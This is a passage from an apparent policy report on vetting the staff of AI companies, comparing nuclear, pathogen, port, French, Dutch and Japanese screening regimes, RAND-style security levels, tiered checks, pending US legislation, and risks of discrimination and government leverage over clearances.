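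TSA's *TWIC Dashboard* (2012) shows that by August 2012, TSA had sent 106,538 letters telling applicants that they appeared to be ineligible. About half of them appealed, and TSA granted 49,757 of the 50,998 appeals, nearly 98%. Incomplete criminal records are a likely reason so many appeals succeeded, since a record may show an arrest but not that prosecutors dropped the case. The figures are old, but they suggest that an AI company that relied on automated checks without a proper appeal would probably reject some people by mistake.

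The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general found that TSA's leadership did not oversee the TWIC program well enough and that the background check did not make proper use of fraud detection (DHS OIG 2016). An outside assessment, summarized in DHS's *TWIC Report to Congress*, later rated the vetting standards appropriate. Both could be right, because TSA may have chosen sensible criteria and applied them badly.

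A credential's value also depends on how it is checked at the entrance. GAO reported that only ports that serve large passenger ships currently have to use electronic readers to verify the card and the holder's fingerprints. Other high-risk sites have until 2029 to comply.

Chemical plants no longer have a federal vetting program of their own. From 2015, operators of high-risk plants had to make sure the government checked staff and unescorted visitors against its terrorist watchlist. Congress let the program's legal authority expire in July 2023. By then, according to GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026), the program covered about 500,000 people and had identified 13 people on the watchlist.

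The checks found only thirteen matches among half a million people, but they were cheap. The government spent about $500,000 a year on them for roughly eight years, or about $8 per person vetted and $300,000 per match. A match does not prove that someone planned an attack, and the value of finding one depends on what officials did next.

Plant operators cannot replace these checks with their own because they have no access to the watchlist. GAO recommended that the responsible agency find a way for companies to have staff vetted voluntarily, and ask Congress for new powers if necessary. The Department of Homeland Security rejected the recommendation in August 2026. Officials had earlier mentioned privacy problems and uncertainty about costs and how many companies would take part. They had not formally assessed whether existing law allowed a voluntary program. AI companies that asked the government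 to check their staff could face the same difficulties, even if the government also wanted the checks.

### Restricted research zones in France

France vets people for certain research even when the information is not classified. A *zone à régime restrictif* (ZRR), or restricted-access zone, is a laboratory or part of one that holds sensitive knowledge or technology. The zones exist in public and private research, and the intelligence services screen people who apply to work in them, according to SNESUP (2025), a French union of university teachers. The rules cover access to information on computers as well as entry to the rooms, and the penal code penalizes violations.

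The head of the institution formally authorizes each person after the responsible ministry gives its opinion. A rejected applicant can go to an administrative court.

These zones are probably the closest existing model for an AI laboratory, because they protect knowledge as well as dangerous materials. They are also spreading into computer science. Inria, the national computer science institute, plans to put all its research centers in restricted zones during 2026, according to a complaint by the union CFDT in an amendment published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. CFDT also says the number of laboratories affected is reportedly growing by 20% a year without real consultation of staff. It opposes the expansion, so its figures need independent confirmation.

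The French experience suggests that such a system is hard to keep small. The zones originally covered fields closely linked to defense, according to the same text, but research managers now ask to have entire laboratories included. They have good reason to ask, since a theft from an unprotected laboratory would look worse than slow hiring. An AI company might likewise start by vetting the engineers who can copy its model weights and end up vetting nearly everyone.

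### The Netherlands and Japan

Dutch ministers can designate a job as a "position of confidentiality" if the person who holds it could harm national security. Many of these jobs are in government, but others are at airports, defense contractors and companies that run vital services. The employer may not put anyone in the position until the person has a certificate of no objection. The civilian or military intelligence service investigates the person's criminal record, activities that threaten the state, and personal conduct and circumstances. The responsible minister decides, usually through the service, and a rejected person can object and then go to court.

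The government can refuse the certificate because it has too little information about an applicant, even if it has found nothing against them. That can happen to people who have lived in countries whose authorities do not cooperate with the Dutch services. Many AI researchers come from China, so the same rule at an AI company could exclude a large number of them.

Dutch universities and research institutes mostly fall outside this system. In 2025, the government published a draft law to screen researchers and some students who wanted to work with sensitive technology, whatever their nationality. It expected an agency of the justice ministry to screen roughly 8,000 people a year. The draft concerned research institutions, so it would not have covered a private company training its own model.

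Japan's newest vetting law is closer to the American clearance system. The Act on the Protection and Utilization of Important Economic Security Information, which took effect in May 2025, lets the government designate information it holds about critical infrastructure and supply chains, and share it with approved companies. Employees who need the information must consent to an assessment that covers links to espionage or terrorism, criminal record, past handling of information, drugs, alcohol, mental health, finances and the nationality of close relatives.

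The Cabinet Office investigates the employee, and the agency that holds the information decides whether to approve them. Approval lasts up to ten years. The employer learns the result but not the details, and may not use the result for other purposes. An employee who disagrees can complain to the agency.

Japan vets some private employees for reasons of economic security, but only to protect the government's information. An engineer in Tokyo who trains a company's own model does not need an assessment, just as an American engineer doing the same work does not need a clearance.

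### China's travel limits

China reportedly limits where some AI researchers can travel. In early 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly because they might reveal confidential information. The Information reported that some employees of DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not travel abroad freely and that its parent company was holding their passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and the Chinese government has not published rules on who is restricted or how they can appeal.

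Unlike vetting, travel limits do not require anyone to judge whether a particular researcher is trustworthy. They make it harder for a foreign government or company to meet and recruit any researcher they cover. But they do little to stop someone from sending a file over the internet, and they may encourage researchers to leave for good while they can. The United States would have trouble copying them because the Supreme Court has held that the Constitution protects the freedom to travel abroad, although the government can restrict that freedom for serious national security reasons.

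### The regimes compared

| Regime | Who investigates | Who decides | How a person can challenge a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear power plants | The operator, with federal criminal records | The operator | Independent review within the company |
| US pathogen laboratories | The FBI; for the most dangerous agents, also the laboratory | The health or agriculture department | Appeal to the department |
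| US ports | TSA | TSA | Appeal or waiver |
| US chemical plants (lapsed in 2023) | The government, for terrorist ties; the plant, for other checks | The plant, for access to its site | Request to correct mistaken data in the terrorism check |
| French restricted zones | Intelligence services | The institution, after the ministry's opinion | Administrative court |
| Dutch positions of confidentiality | Intelligence services | The responsible minister | Objection, then court |
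| Japanese economic security information | Cabinet Office | The agency that holds the information | Complaint to the agency |

### What carries over to AI companies

The nuclear and pathogen rules both depend on what a person can do, not on job title or a document's classification. That test fits model weights well. It would cover an engineer who trains the model, an administrator who can change permissions, and a cloud provider's employee who could reach the files. It would leave out a recruiter who can do none of these things.

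Both systems also admit noncitizens, so the law can require serious vetting without the citizenship rule that makes ordinary clearances a poor fit for AI companies. However, the nuclear rules emphasize credit and criminal history, which would probably have revealed nothing about Linwei Ding when Google hired him. Vetting for AI companies would need to focus more on outside employment and foreign government money.

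The government and an AI company could also divide vetting as the government and pathogen laboratories do, with the government searching its own records and the company watching activity at work. The company would then not need to see an engineer's whole security file, and the government would not need to monitor the office.

Nuclear plants apply stricter checks to a few jobs, and this approach would also suit AI companies. Sharing denials between companies would stop one from unknowingly hiring someone a competitor had found untrustworthy, but it is riskier because a single mistake could shut an engineer out of the whole industry. Nuclear operators share denials under rules that also guarantee a review, and people denied by AI companies would need at least the same protection.

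### What does not carry over

Operators of nuclear plants and pathogen laboratories know what they must guard and where it is. A laboratory's registration lists its select agents, the rooms where people use them and everyone with access. Even so, registered organizations reported nine losses in 2024, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed most of them to record-keeping problems. An AI company could keep a similar register for its model weights because they are identifiable files on known systems, but it would have to track every copy.

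It could not do this for algorithmic insights, because nobody can count the copies of an insight. An insight may begin as a remark in a meeting, appear in part in a published paper and reach a competitor through someone who worked it out independently. A law that required vetting for everyone who knew "sensitive AI methods" could cover most of a company's technical staff, as well as professors and students who had never worked there.

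The French zones deal with this problem by drawing a boundary around a workplace instead of listing every sensitive idea. That works best when the sensitive work stays in one laboratory. AI researchers often work from laptops, share code across offices and discuss results with other teams, so a company would first have to separate its most sensitive research from the rest. Otherwise the boundary would enclose almost the whole company or leave out many of the people who know its most valuable methods.

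## What vetting could AI companies adopt themselves?

An AI company can vet its staff more thoroughly without a new law. It could run roughly the most thorough checks employment law allows on the few dozen people who can copy its model weights, and lighter checks on everyone else. Researchers have published several such schemes for grading security. The main disagreement is about how much speed and openness a company should give up for the strictest protection.

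### RAND's five security levels

The best-known scheme comes from the nonprofit research organization RAND (2024), which interviewed about 30 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry. It defined five security levels for model weights according to the attacker each should withstand. Level 1 should stop an amateur with a few days and $1,000. Level 5 should withstand a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, which might involve 1,000 people, several years and $1 billion.

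*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) adapted the levels to the techniques and knowledge behind a model. It draws on consultations with 20 experts, half at a workshop in San Francisco and half remotely, and on individual interviews with eight experts. The workshop took place in May 2025, more than a year before the report came out on July 20, 2026. Only one of the 20 listed AI research as an area of expertise, so the results are better evidence of what security specialists want than of what researchers would accept.

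The table lists the main personnel measures. Each level also includes the measures from the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should withstand | For model weights | For algorithmic insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic security training for new staff | Confidentiality agreements that explicitly cover insights |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Regular compulsory training; drills to find and teach staff who ignore the rules | Training about spies and thieves; formal exit procedures; protection for staff who report problems |
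| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | A program to detect insider threats; a way for staff to report risks | Background checks for sensitive roles; software that flags unusual behavior; random checks of desks and devices |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | A more advanced insider program; occasional tests of employees' integrity; vetting of investors | Reporting relationships that could expose someone to pressure; approval for foreign travel; compulsory vacations; searches on leaving secure areas |
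| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Supervised access for everyone; personal protection for executives and key staff | Government clearances or an equivalent; no remote work; possibly housing on site |

Some of these measures catch problems that a background check would miss. During a compulsory vacation, for example, a colleague takes over the absent person's duties and may notice misuse. Training matters because a foreign agent can hide their identity. RAND gives the example of someone who pays an employee to try out a new product, an offer the employee may think is legitimate.

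Protection against insiders begins only at level 3. RAND warns that insiders are one of the biggest risks to a company at level 2, so a company that follows all of RAND's level 2 advice could still be an easy target for its own staff.

RAND particularly emphasizes reducing the number of people with access to model weights. Some of its experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless that number falls to the "low tens", while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. A company can avoid part of this dispute by giving researchers software that lets them use the weights but makes copying them difficult.

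### What levels 4 and 5 would cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect staff to notice the constraints at level 3, which they compare to security at defense contractors. Levels 4 and 5 would probably change how the whole organization works. Protecting insights constrains staff more than protecting weights, because it means restricting conversations, documents and travel.

They illustrate this with an imaginary researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. She wants to know how another team's unusually efficient training recipe depends on the data:

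- With no restrictions, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read.
- At level 2, her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary.
- At level 3, the summary goes through a monitored channel, and the transfer triggers an alert because it is the first between the two teams.
- At level 4, two authorized people must approve the transfer, and a hidden marker identifies her copy if it leaks.
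- At level 5, she does not know who works on the recipe. Two researchers write the summary, a security officer reviews it, and staff hand it over on a storage device under a two-person rule.

At level 5, getting an answer that once took a single message might take days, but a spy on Dr. Chen's team would learn almost nothing about the recipe. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues acknowledge that planted employees are hard to detect even at level 4, where the main defense is to confine each person to one area of research. They call clearances a more direct but still imperfect defense.

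The experts mostly agreed that strong security would require the strictest measures and that these would be costly, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth the cost.

A company could not adopt all of level 5 on its own, because it cannot order clearances and, in most cases, cannot restrict hiring to citizens. It would also need to draft level 4's rules on relationships and travel carefully to avoid discriminating by national origin.

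### Where companies stand now

Nobody has published a reliable ranking of AI companies by security level. Thiergart (2025), in her talk *Security*, estimated that most frontier AI companies were finishing level 2 for weights and moving to level 3. She thought a few might have started on level 4 and others were much further behind. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want to make level 5 possible. She knows the companies well, but this was her own impression as of May 2025.

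Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest that most frontier developers "might already" follow the measures at the lower levels for insights. In August 2026, Anthropic still did not claim to protect its weights against staff who can access them, which seems to leave it short of RAND's level 3.

### Plans for level 5

In 2024, RAND judged that no company could yet reach level 5. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote both RAND reports, proposes a national program to develop the missing tools over two to three years. He wants companies and the government to be able to deploy level 5 protection quickly if AI becomes important enough to national security, without having to use all of it now.

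Nevo proposes that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Pentagon's vetting agency, DCSA, develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. The process would have to balance security against the speed of hiring. It might also require exemptions from employment law, and he cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for these. He also wants clear procedures for employees to contact the government if they receive threats. Anyone who could single-handedly undermine an important system might eventually need special protection.

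The SL5 Task Force's standard also proposes graduated vetting, monitoring and access controls, according to Just Security. In her talk, Thiergart argued that the industry does not have time to switch to an all-citizen staff. She would instead admit "anybody who wants to be on Team USA" and can pass a new set of checks.

This conflicts with Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' version of level 5, which limits the most sensitive insights to people cleared by a single country and rules out routine sharing with foreign staff. Thiergart's approach seems more practical. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad. Many of them may now be citizens, but a citizens-only rule would still exclude a large share of the people who know how to build these models. But nobody has yet shown that a new set of checks could replace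 a clearance in protecting against a determined foreign state.

### How other industries manage foreign staff

Defense, aerospace and chip companies have employed foreign engineers on sensitive work for decades. They have to follow the deemed-export rule, under which showing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, a chip company in Texas may need a license to show a controlled design to an Indian engineer on a work visa.

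Companies manage this with a technology control plan, a written set of procedures for who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department looks for six elements in a plan:

- commitment from management
- physical security
- information security
- personnel screening
- training
- self-evaluation

An AI company may need such a plan even if its model is not itself controlled. An engineer who tests an unreleased model's knowledge of weapons could get an answer that counts as controlled technology. A chip company can log who opened a file, but at an AI company the controlled information may not exist until someone asks a model for it. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies record what employees ask internal models and what the models answer.

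When an employee needs a license, the company applies for that person individually, submits a resume and keeps them away from the controlled work until the government decides. People from some partner countries can see certain technology without a license, but Chinese nationals have no comparable exception. The rules for military technology are stricter still, and government policy is to deny such licenses for Chinese nationals. Just Security suggests that companies may have to exclude them from some tests of weapons knowledge, though not from unreleased models in general.

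These plans have a serious gap as a defense against insiders. Export law treats permanent residents like citizens, so a plan that screened only foreign persons would not have covered Linwei Ding or Abdulrahman Alfozan, both permanent residents.

### Matching the checks to the access

In July 2026, Just Security proposed adding graded vetting to these plans. The depth of the check would depend on how much harm someone could do with their access:

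- **Most staff:** the company confirms their immigration status and checks their names against government lists of restricted people and organizations.
- **People who use unreleased models or test them for dangerous abilities:** the company also reviews their foreign contacts.
- **The few who can move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards:** they get the fullest scrutiny, including a detailed questionnaire, criteria adapted from the government's adjudicative guidelines, and continuous vetting.

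The review of foreign contacts is modeled on a rule for arms exports. The review covers regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or citizens, business or financial ties, and other signs that someone might pass technology on. Under that rule, nationality alone does not disqualify anyone.

The Just Security proposal is meant for foreign employees, but a company should apply the same checks to everyone in a given role. This would cover permanent residents and citizens with hidden foreign ties and reduce the risk of a discrimination claim. The company's questions should also be narrower than the arms rule's criteria, under which an engineer who calls her parents in China every week has "continuing contact" with Chinese citizens. California's ICRAA would still apply to any report from an outside firm.

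### An example with five roles

Suppose an AI company divides its 2,000 employees into three tiers based on Just Security's proposal, with Tier 3 getting the fullest checks.

| Role | What they can do | Tier | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters, salespeople and office staff | Use released models | 1 | 900 |
| Product engineers | Build software around released models | 1 | 600 |
| Researchers and safety testers | Use unreleased models through software that prevents copying | 2 | 440 |
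| Administrators of the systems that hold weights | Copy weights or change who has access | 3 | 35 |
| Engineers who maintain safeguards | Switch off the filters on a model | 3 | 25 |

Tier 3 contains 60 people, or 3% of the company. Ten years of Top Secret vetting for all of them would cost about $432,000 at the government's prices. Private investigations might cost more, but the total would still be small compared with the cost of training a model.

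A small top tier also limits the harm from false alarms. At the 16% error rate in the National Research Council's polygraph example, a check would wrongly flag about 10 people in Tier 3, compared with about 320 if the company checked everyone.

The number of people in each tier depends heavily on the company's decisions about access. If the company let its product engineers use unreleased models in their daily work, Tier 2 would grow from 440 people to 1,040, more than half the staff. Restricting access to those models would often be cheaper than vetting everyone who could use them. The company would also have to extend the tiers to outsiders not counted in the table, such as a cloud provider's administrators.

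Sorting people by their access to models also misses some of those who know the most. A senior researcher may understand the whole training method but be unable to copy the weights, which would put her in Tier 2. If the company moved 20 such people to Tier 3, the top tier would still hold only 80 people, or 4% of the staff.

### Slower work and lost recruits

Thiergart considers government clearances too slow for the AI industry and believes the strict separation of information in most government programs would reduce productivity too much. Tiered vetting avoids most of the delay, since only 60 jobs in the example require the longest checks.

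Separating information is more disruptive than vetting because it slows down everyone who needs an answer from another team, not just new hires. A company might therefore do best to vet its top tier thoroughly and put only its most valuable methods in closed projects.

Some researchers might refuse to be vetted, but nobody seems to have measured how many. Thiergart says frontier engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data center. Filling out a questionnaire about outside income is a much smaller burden, though some may still object to sharing their finances with an employer. They could also work elsewhere. Just Security notes that China recruits leading researchers from abroad, including some with no previous ties to the country.

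A company could measure this itself by telling applicants which tier a job belongs to and recording how many withdraw. Existing staff would be harder to vet, since they accepted their jobs under different rules. The company could offer those who refuse vetting a similar job without access to model weights, but if many took the offer or quit, it would lose some of its most experienced administrators.

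### Competitors that do less

Nevo, too, expects competition to limit spending on security. He adds that a company's profits might not suffer in peacetime if a foreign state hid a flaw in its model to exploit in a future war. When Nevo wrote, Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security, which does not cover insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

His argument is strongest against isolated buildings, travel restrictions and bans on remote work, which would slow a company's research every day. It is a much weaker reason not to vet 60 people, because a company could do that alone without falling far behind its competitors.

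### Proving it to outsiders

A company could claim to meet level 3 even if no one outside could confirm it. RAND designed its levels as a rough guide, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn against using theirs as a compliance checklist. Even an accurate claim about vetting would not prove that the weights were safe, because good personnel checks do not secure a forgotten copy on a badly protected server.

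RAND recommends external security reviews from level 2 onward and, at level 3, an elite outside team that tests whether an insider could steal the weights. Nevo proposes that the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA run exercises every quarter, including some using an employee's login. Such exercises would show how much damage a dishonest employee could do, but not how well the company can identify one.

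An auditor could check the vetting more directly by comparing the company's list of vetted people with the permissions recorded on its systems. The auditor could also measure how many people the company vetted before giving them access, and how long it took to act on a warning. If 90 people had permission to copy the weights but the company had vetted only 60 of them, the auditor would find the 30 unvetted people without reading anyone's personal file.

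## Should the government vet AI company employees?

Proposals for government involvement range from making companies describe their own vetting to requiring clearances for everyone who works near model weights. Members of Congress have sponsored some of the mildest proposals and the president has signed others, while the strictest come mostly from outside government. No bill in the current Congress seems to require background investigations of AI engineers.

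The main argument for government involvement is that a company cannot search intelligence files or confirm much of what an applicant tells it. The strength of the objections depends on how involved the government becomes.

### Reporting duties for Pentagon suppliers

Senators Jim Banks (R-Indiana) and Kirsten Gillibrand (D-New York) introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the bill would cover companies that have or want Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. To be covered, a company must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did.

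The Pentagon would have 180 days to write rules requiring these suppliers to report how they vet staff, control access and protect model weights. They would submit the information with every bid and recertify it at least every 90 days. They would also have 72 hours to report known or suspected espionage, theft and sabotage, and anything that posed an acute national security risk.

The bill does not appear to set a minimum standard for vetting. A company that ran only an ordinary background check could apparently comply by saying so, though the Pentagon might then prefer a competitor. Even so, officials would learn more than the public knows now. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the Financial Times it runs strict personnel vetting, but outsiders cannot tell what that involves.

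The bill would also not cover any AI company that does little business with the Pentagon. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies and left out Anthropic. If Anthropic neither held nor sought large contracts, a defense contractor that used Anthropic's models might have to report while Anthropic did not.

S. 5601 went to the Senate Armed Services Committee and will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027. Its best chance of passing may be as part of the annual defense bill. In an interview summarized in Fox's *Sen Jim Banks warns of Chinese insider threats in US AI labs*, Banks said he had worked on reporting requirements for the defense bill. Congress had not agreed on a final version of that bill by mid-November, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

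Several related measures also stop short of vetting anyone:

- An amendment filed in June with the House Rules Committee (2026) would have the Pentagon issue voluntary guidance to AI contractors on insider threats.
- Another Gillibrand bill, S. 4656, published on GovInfo, lists foreign attempts to get at AI secrets through "insider threats" and "compromised personnel" among its incidents.
- A bill from Senators Todd Young and Mark Kelly would have the NSA write security guidance for advanced AI, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Introduce AI Security Readiness Act*.

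Banks also wrote to the Pentagon and the White House budget office on October 7. According to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*, he asked the Pentagon to find out what AI companies do about counterintelligence, who can access their most sensitive assets and where the gaps are. As evidence of the threat, he cited the January conviction of a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, for economic espionage. A judge had thrown out Ding's espionage convictions before Banks wrote the letters.

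### Voluntary help with vetting

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued on June 5, gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the NSA 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" AI companies. The partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but the memorandum does not define that assistance, fund it or require any company to take part.

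The deadline passed on October 3. It is unclear whether any company has received help with vetting. On October 7, Banks was still asking the Pentagon to collect basic information about the companies' security, which suggests that any partnerships had made little progress.

The government could probably help most by searching its records. With an applicant's consent, a company could send the person's name and passport details to an agency, which would check its files and return only a recommendation. This could catch someone using a stolen identity. Constantin reported that Anthropic, in the filing for its stock market listing, said people had sought jobs there under false identities and that it expected more to try.

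A voluntary program might still face legal challenges. A court would have to decide whether a presidential memorandum is close enough to a statute or executive order for Title VII's national security exception to apply. The Department of Homeland Security rejected a similar idea for chemical plants in August 2026, so agencies may not be eager to take on the work.

Sella Nevo has proposed a federal screening process for AI staff with sensitive access. This would go further, especially if Congress made it compulsory, which would make it similar to the rules for nuclear plants.

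### Clearances for selected staff

AI companies have asked for more clearances. In recommendations to the White House in March 2025, Anthropic urged the government to speed up clearances for people in the industry so that companies and intelligence agencies could work together more easily.

Sharing warnings with only a few cleared people could also cause problems. If a classified warning concerned one of the company's engineers and the chief executive had no clearance, the head of security might have to restrict that engineer's access without being able to tell the chief executive why.

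To also vet the administrators who can copy a model's weights, the government would have to relax the rule that contractors can get clearances only for classified work.

### Clearances for everyone near the weights

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known case for clearances in his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He argued that AI companies' secrets would soon be among the country's most important, and that the companies protected them about as well as an ordinary startup protects its own. He called for intense vetting and clearances, regular tests of employees' integrity, constant monitoring, less freedom to leave, and strict limits on sharing information internally. Staff would work in secure rooms like those government agencies use for classified material.

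Aschenbrenner thought companies could not reach this standard without the government, and he expected the most advanced research to become a government project within a few years. His argument depends heavily on his forecast that AI would soon decide the balance of military power. Someone who considers this less likely could accept his description of the threat and still prefer lighter checks.

The number of clearances would depend on what "near" means. In the earlier example of a company with 2,000 employees, 60 people could copy weights or switch off safeguards, and another 440 could use unreleased models. Clearing all 500 for Top Secret would cost only about $3.6 million over ten years at government prices. But if 40% of them were not citizens, 200 people could not normally apply.

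### What the government is considering now

President Trump's Super Intelligence Force could propose stronger vetting, but it has not publicly done so. Its four leaders, whom Trump named in October 2026, include Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose office sets the rules for clearances, and Scott Kupor, whose Office of Personnel Management sets the rules for federal suitability checks. The Force therefore has plenty of relevant expertise, but it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

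The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on October 15, 2026, which gave it 120 days, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026) reports that members did not discuss new laws or rules at the first meeting. The Force commissioned a study of AI risks and is building a system for companies to warn the government about breaches, hacks and other problems.

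After the meeting, Clayton called commercial and state-sponsored espionage "realities" and cited the recorder found at OpenAI, but did not claim that a state was behind it, according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. In November the Justice Department created a task force to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). Its job is to investigate wrongdoing, not to decide who may work on a model.

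The strongest new security proposal in Congress concerns AI models instead of employees. The American AI Security Act, introduced on November 10, would generally require the NSA to review powerful models before release, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for investigations and tighter controls on chip exports, but no call to vet executives.

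Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, so the next Congress may approach AI security differently. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects bills on frontier models and national security but warns that divided government makes any new law uncertain.

### Would vetting drive researchers away?

American AI companies rely heavily on people from abroad. Just Security cites an estimate that about 70% of leading researchers in the United States were born or educated abroad. It also cites a count in which 38% of researchers with papers at leading AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had gone to college in China, up from 29% five years earlier. The companies don't publish such figures for their own staff.

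A rule based on nationality can suddenly disrupt a company. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to two models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. Its foreign employees also lost access. The department lifted the order on June 30, but it could impose a similar one on another company's model.

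The Information reported that officials had earlier considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models altogether. They left the idea out of a June executive order after companies objected. The ban would be harsher than any of the vetting proposals, since a foreign engineer could do nothing to earn an exception.

Just Security argues that vetting could help foreign researchers by giving the government a reason to trust particular people instead of excluding all foreigners. That argument holds for a new system open to noncitizens, but ordinary clearances would exclude most foreign researchers.

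It is harder to predict how many researchers would leave because of the checks themselves. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment followed up on 100 leading Chinese AI researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did, after several years of tense relations between the United States and China. But the study could not count students who never came, and none of the 100 had faced compulsory vetting at a private AI company.

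### Would vetting discriminate?

The best-documented cautionary example is the China Initiative, a Justice Department program intended to fight economic espionage that ran from 2018 to 2022. It had some successes, including the prosecution of the intelligence officer Xu Yanjun, but it also pursued academics for failing to disclose ties to China on grant applications, often without alleging that they had passed on any secrets.

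*MIT Technology Review* examined 77 of the cases in 2021. Nearly 90% of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and only about a quarter of the cases included charges under the Economic Espionage Act. In one case, prosecutors accused Gang Chen, an engineering professor at MIT, of hiding Chinese affiliations from the Energy Department. They dropped the case in January 2022 after learning that the department had not required him to disclose them.

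When the Justice Department ended the program, it said a review had found no sign that bias had driven the prosecutions. But it conceded that grouping them under one country's name had created a harmful perception that the department treated people with ties to China differently. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent, published in 2023, 72% said they did not feel safe as academic researchers in the United States. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

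Defenders of vetting can reply that the China Initiative prosecuted people, while a vetting program would only decide who gets access. Being denied access is less serious than being prosecuted, but it also comes without some of the protections a defendant has. Chen could make prosecutors show him their evidence, while an engineer may never learn that an agency quietly advised a company not to hire them.

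Government vetting has also drawn complaints. For years, the State Department barred some employees with clearances from working on countries where they had family or other ties. Andy Kim, now a senator from New Jersey, learned while working at the department that he could not take assignments involving Korea, although he had not applied for any. The department said in 2023 that it would stop imposing such limits as a condition of a clearance.

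A vetting law could reduce the risk by applying the same questions to everyone in a role, judging conduct and specific financial ties, and publishing how often each national group is rejected. Banks's emphasis on Chinese nationals in his Fox interview shows why the law's wording would matter. Agencies that already suspect one nationality are likely to search its members more thoroughly and so find more problems among them.

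### Could the government use vetting as leverage?

An official who decides whether an engineer can hold a job has power over both the engineer and the company. This is probably the hardest objection to answer, because courts rarely overturn clearance decisions.

The main precedent is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a laborer at a submarine base, lost his job after the Navy denied him a clearance because of his criminal record, his failure to disclose some of it, and his past drinking problems. The Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could review only whether the Navy had followed the required procedures, not whether it had good reasons for denying the clearance.

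The government has sometimes mixed security judgments with policy disputes. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the atomic bomb, opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. In 1954 a review board found him loyal but recommended against restoring his clearance, partly because of his conduct in that debate. The Atomic Energy Commission voted four to one against restoring it, but its majority cited his character and associations instead. The Energy Department voided the decision in 2022, citing a flawed and unfair process.

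President Trump's action against Chris Krebs in April 2025 is the closest precedent for using security clearances to put pressure on a technology company. Krebs had led the federal cybersecurity agency and rejected Trump's claims that fraud decided the 2020 election. Trump revoked his clearance and suspended those of other people at SentinelOne, the security company where Krebs worked. The company said that fewer than ten of its employees had clearances. Krebs resigned from the company within days.

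In December 2025, a federal judge temporarily blocked Trump's revocation of Mark Zaid's security clearance. Zaid, a lawyer who represents whistleblowers, had argued that the revocation was retaliation for his work.

The government and Anthropic have already clashed over military use of AI. Anthropic wanted to keep limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted to use them without such restrictions. The administration then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. *Gillibrand, Colleagues Press For Answers On AI Companies’ Engagements With DOD* (2026), from the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, calls the designation unprecedented.

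The memorandum that offers companies help with vetting also directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. Breaking Defense interprets this as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. Today, a company in such a dispute can lose government business but continue to train models. If everyone who administers its model weights needed a clearance, the government could stop much of the company's work by suspending a few dozen clearances.

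Supporters of vetting can fairly point out that the government already had enough power to make Anthropic withdraw two models in June. But vetting would also let an official put pressure on one outspoken engineer without taking on the whole company.

Congress could limit the danger by passing a law that lists the permitted reasons for a denial and sends appeals to an independent panel. The Court in *Egan* left room for legislators to provide more review. The law could also let people keep working during an appeal unless the government showed an immediate threat. Leaving the final decision with the company, as the nuclear rules do, would help less if the company depended on government contracts and was afraid to ignore an agency's advice.

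### What would happen to publication and warnings?

An engineer with a clearance can still publish unclassified work, so requiring clearances would not automatically make an AI company's research secret. In practice, clearance requirements and secrecy would probably go together, because a government that required clearances for AI research would also have a reason to seek the power to classify it.

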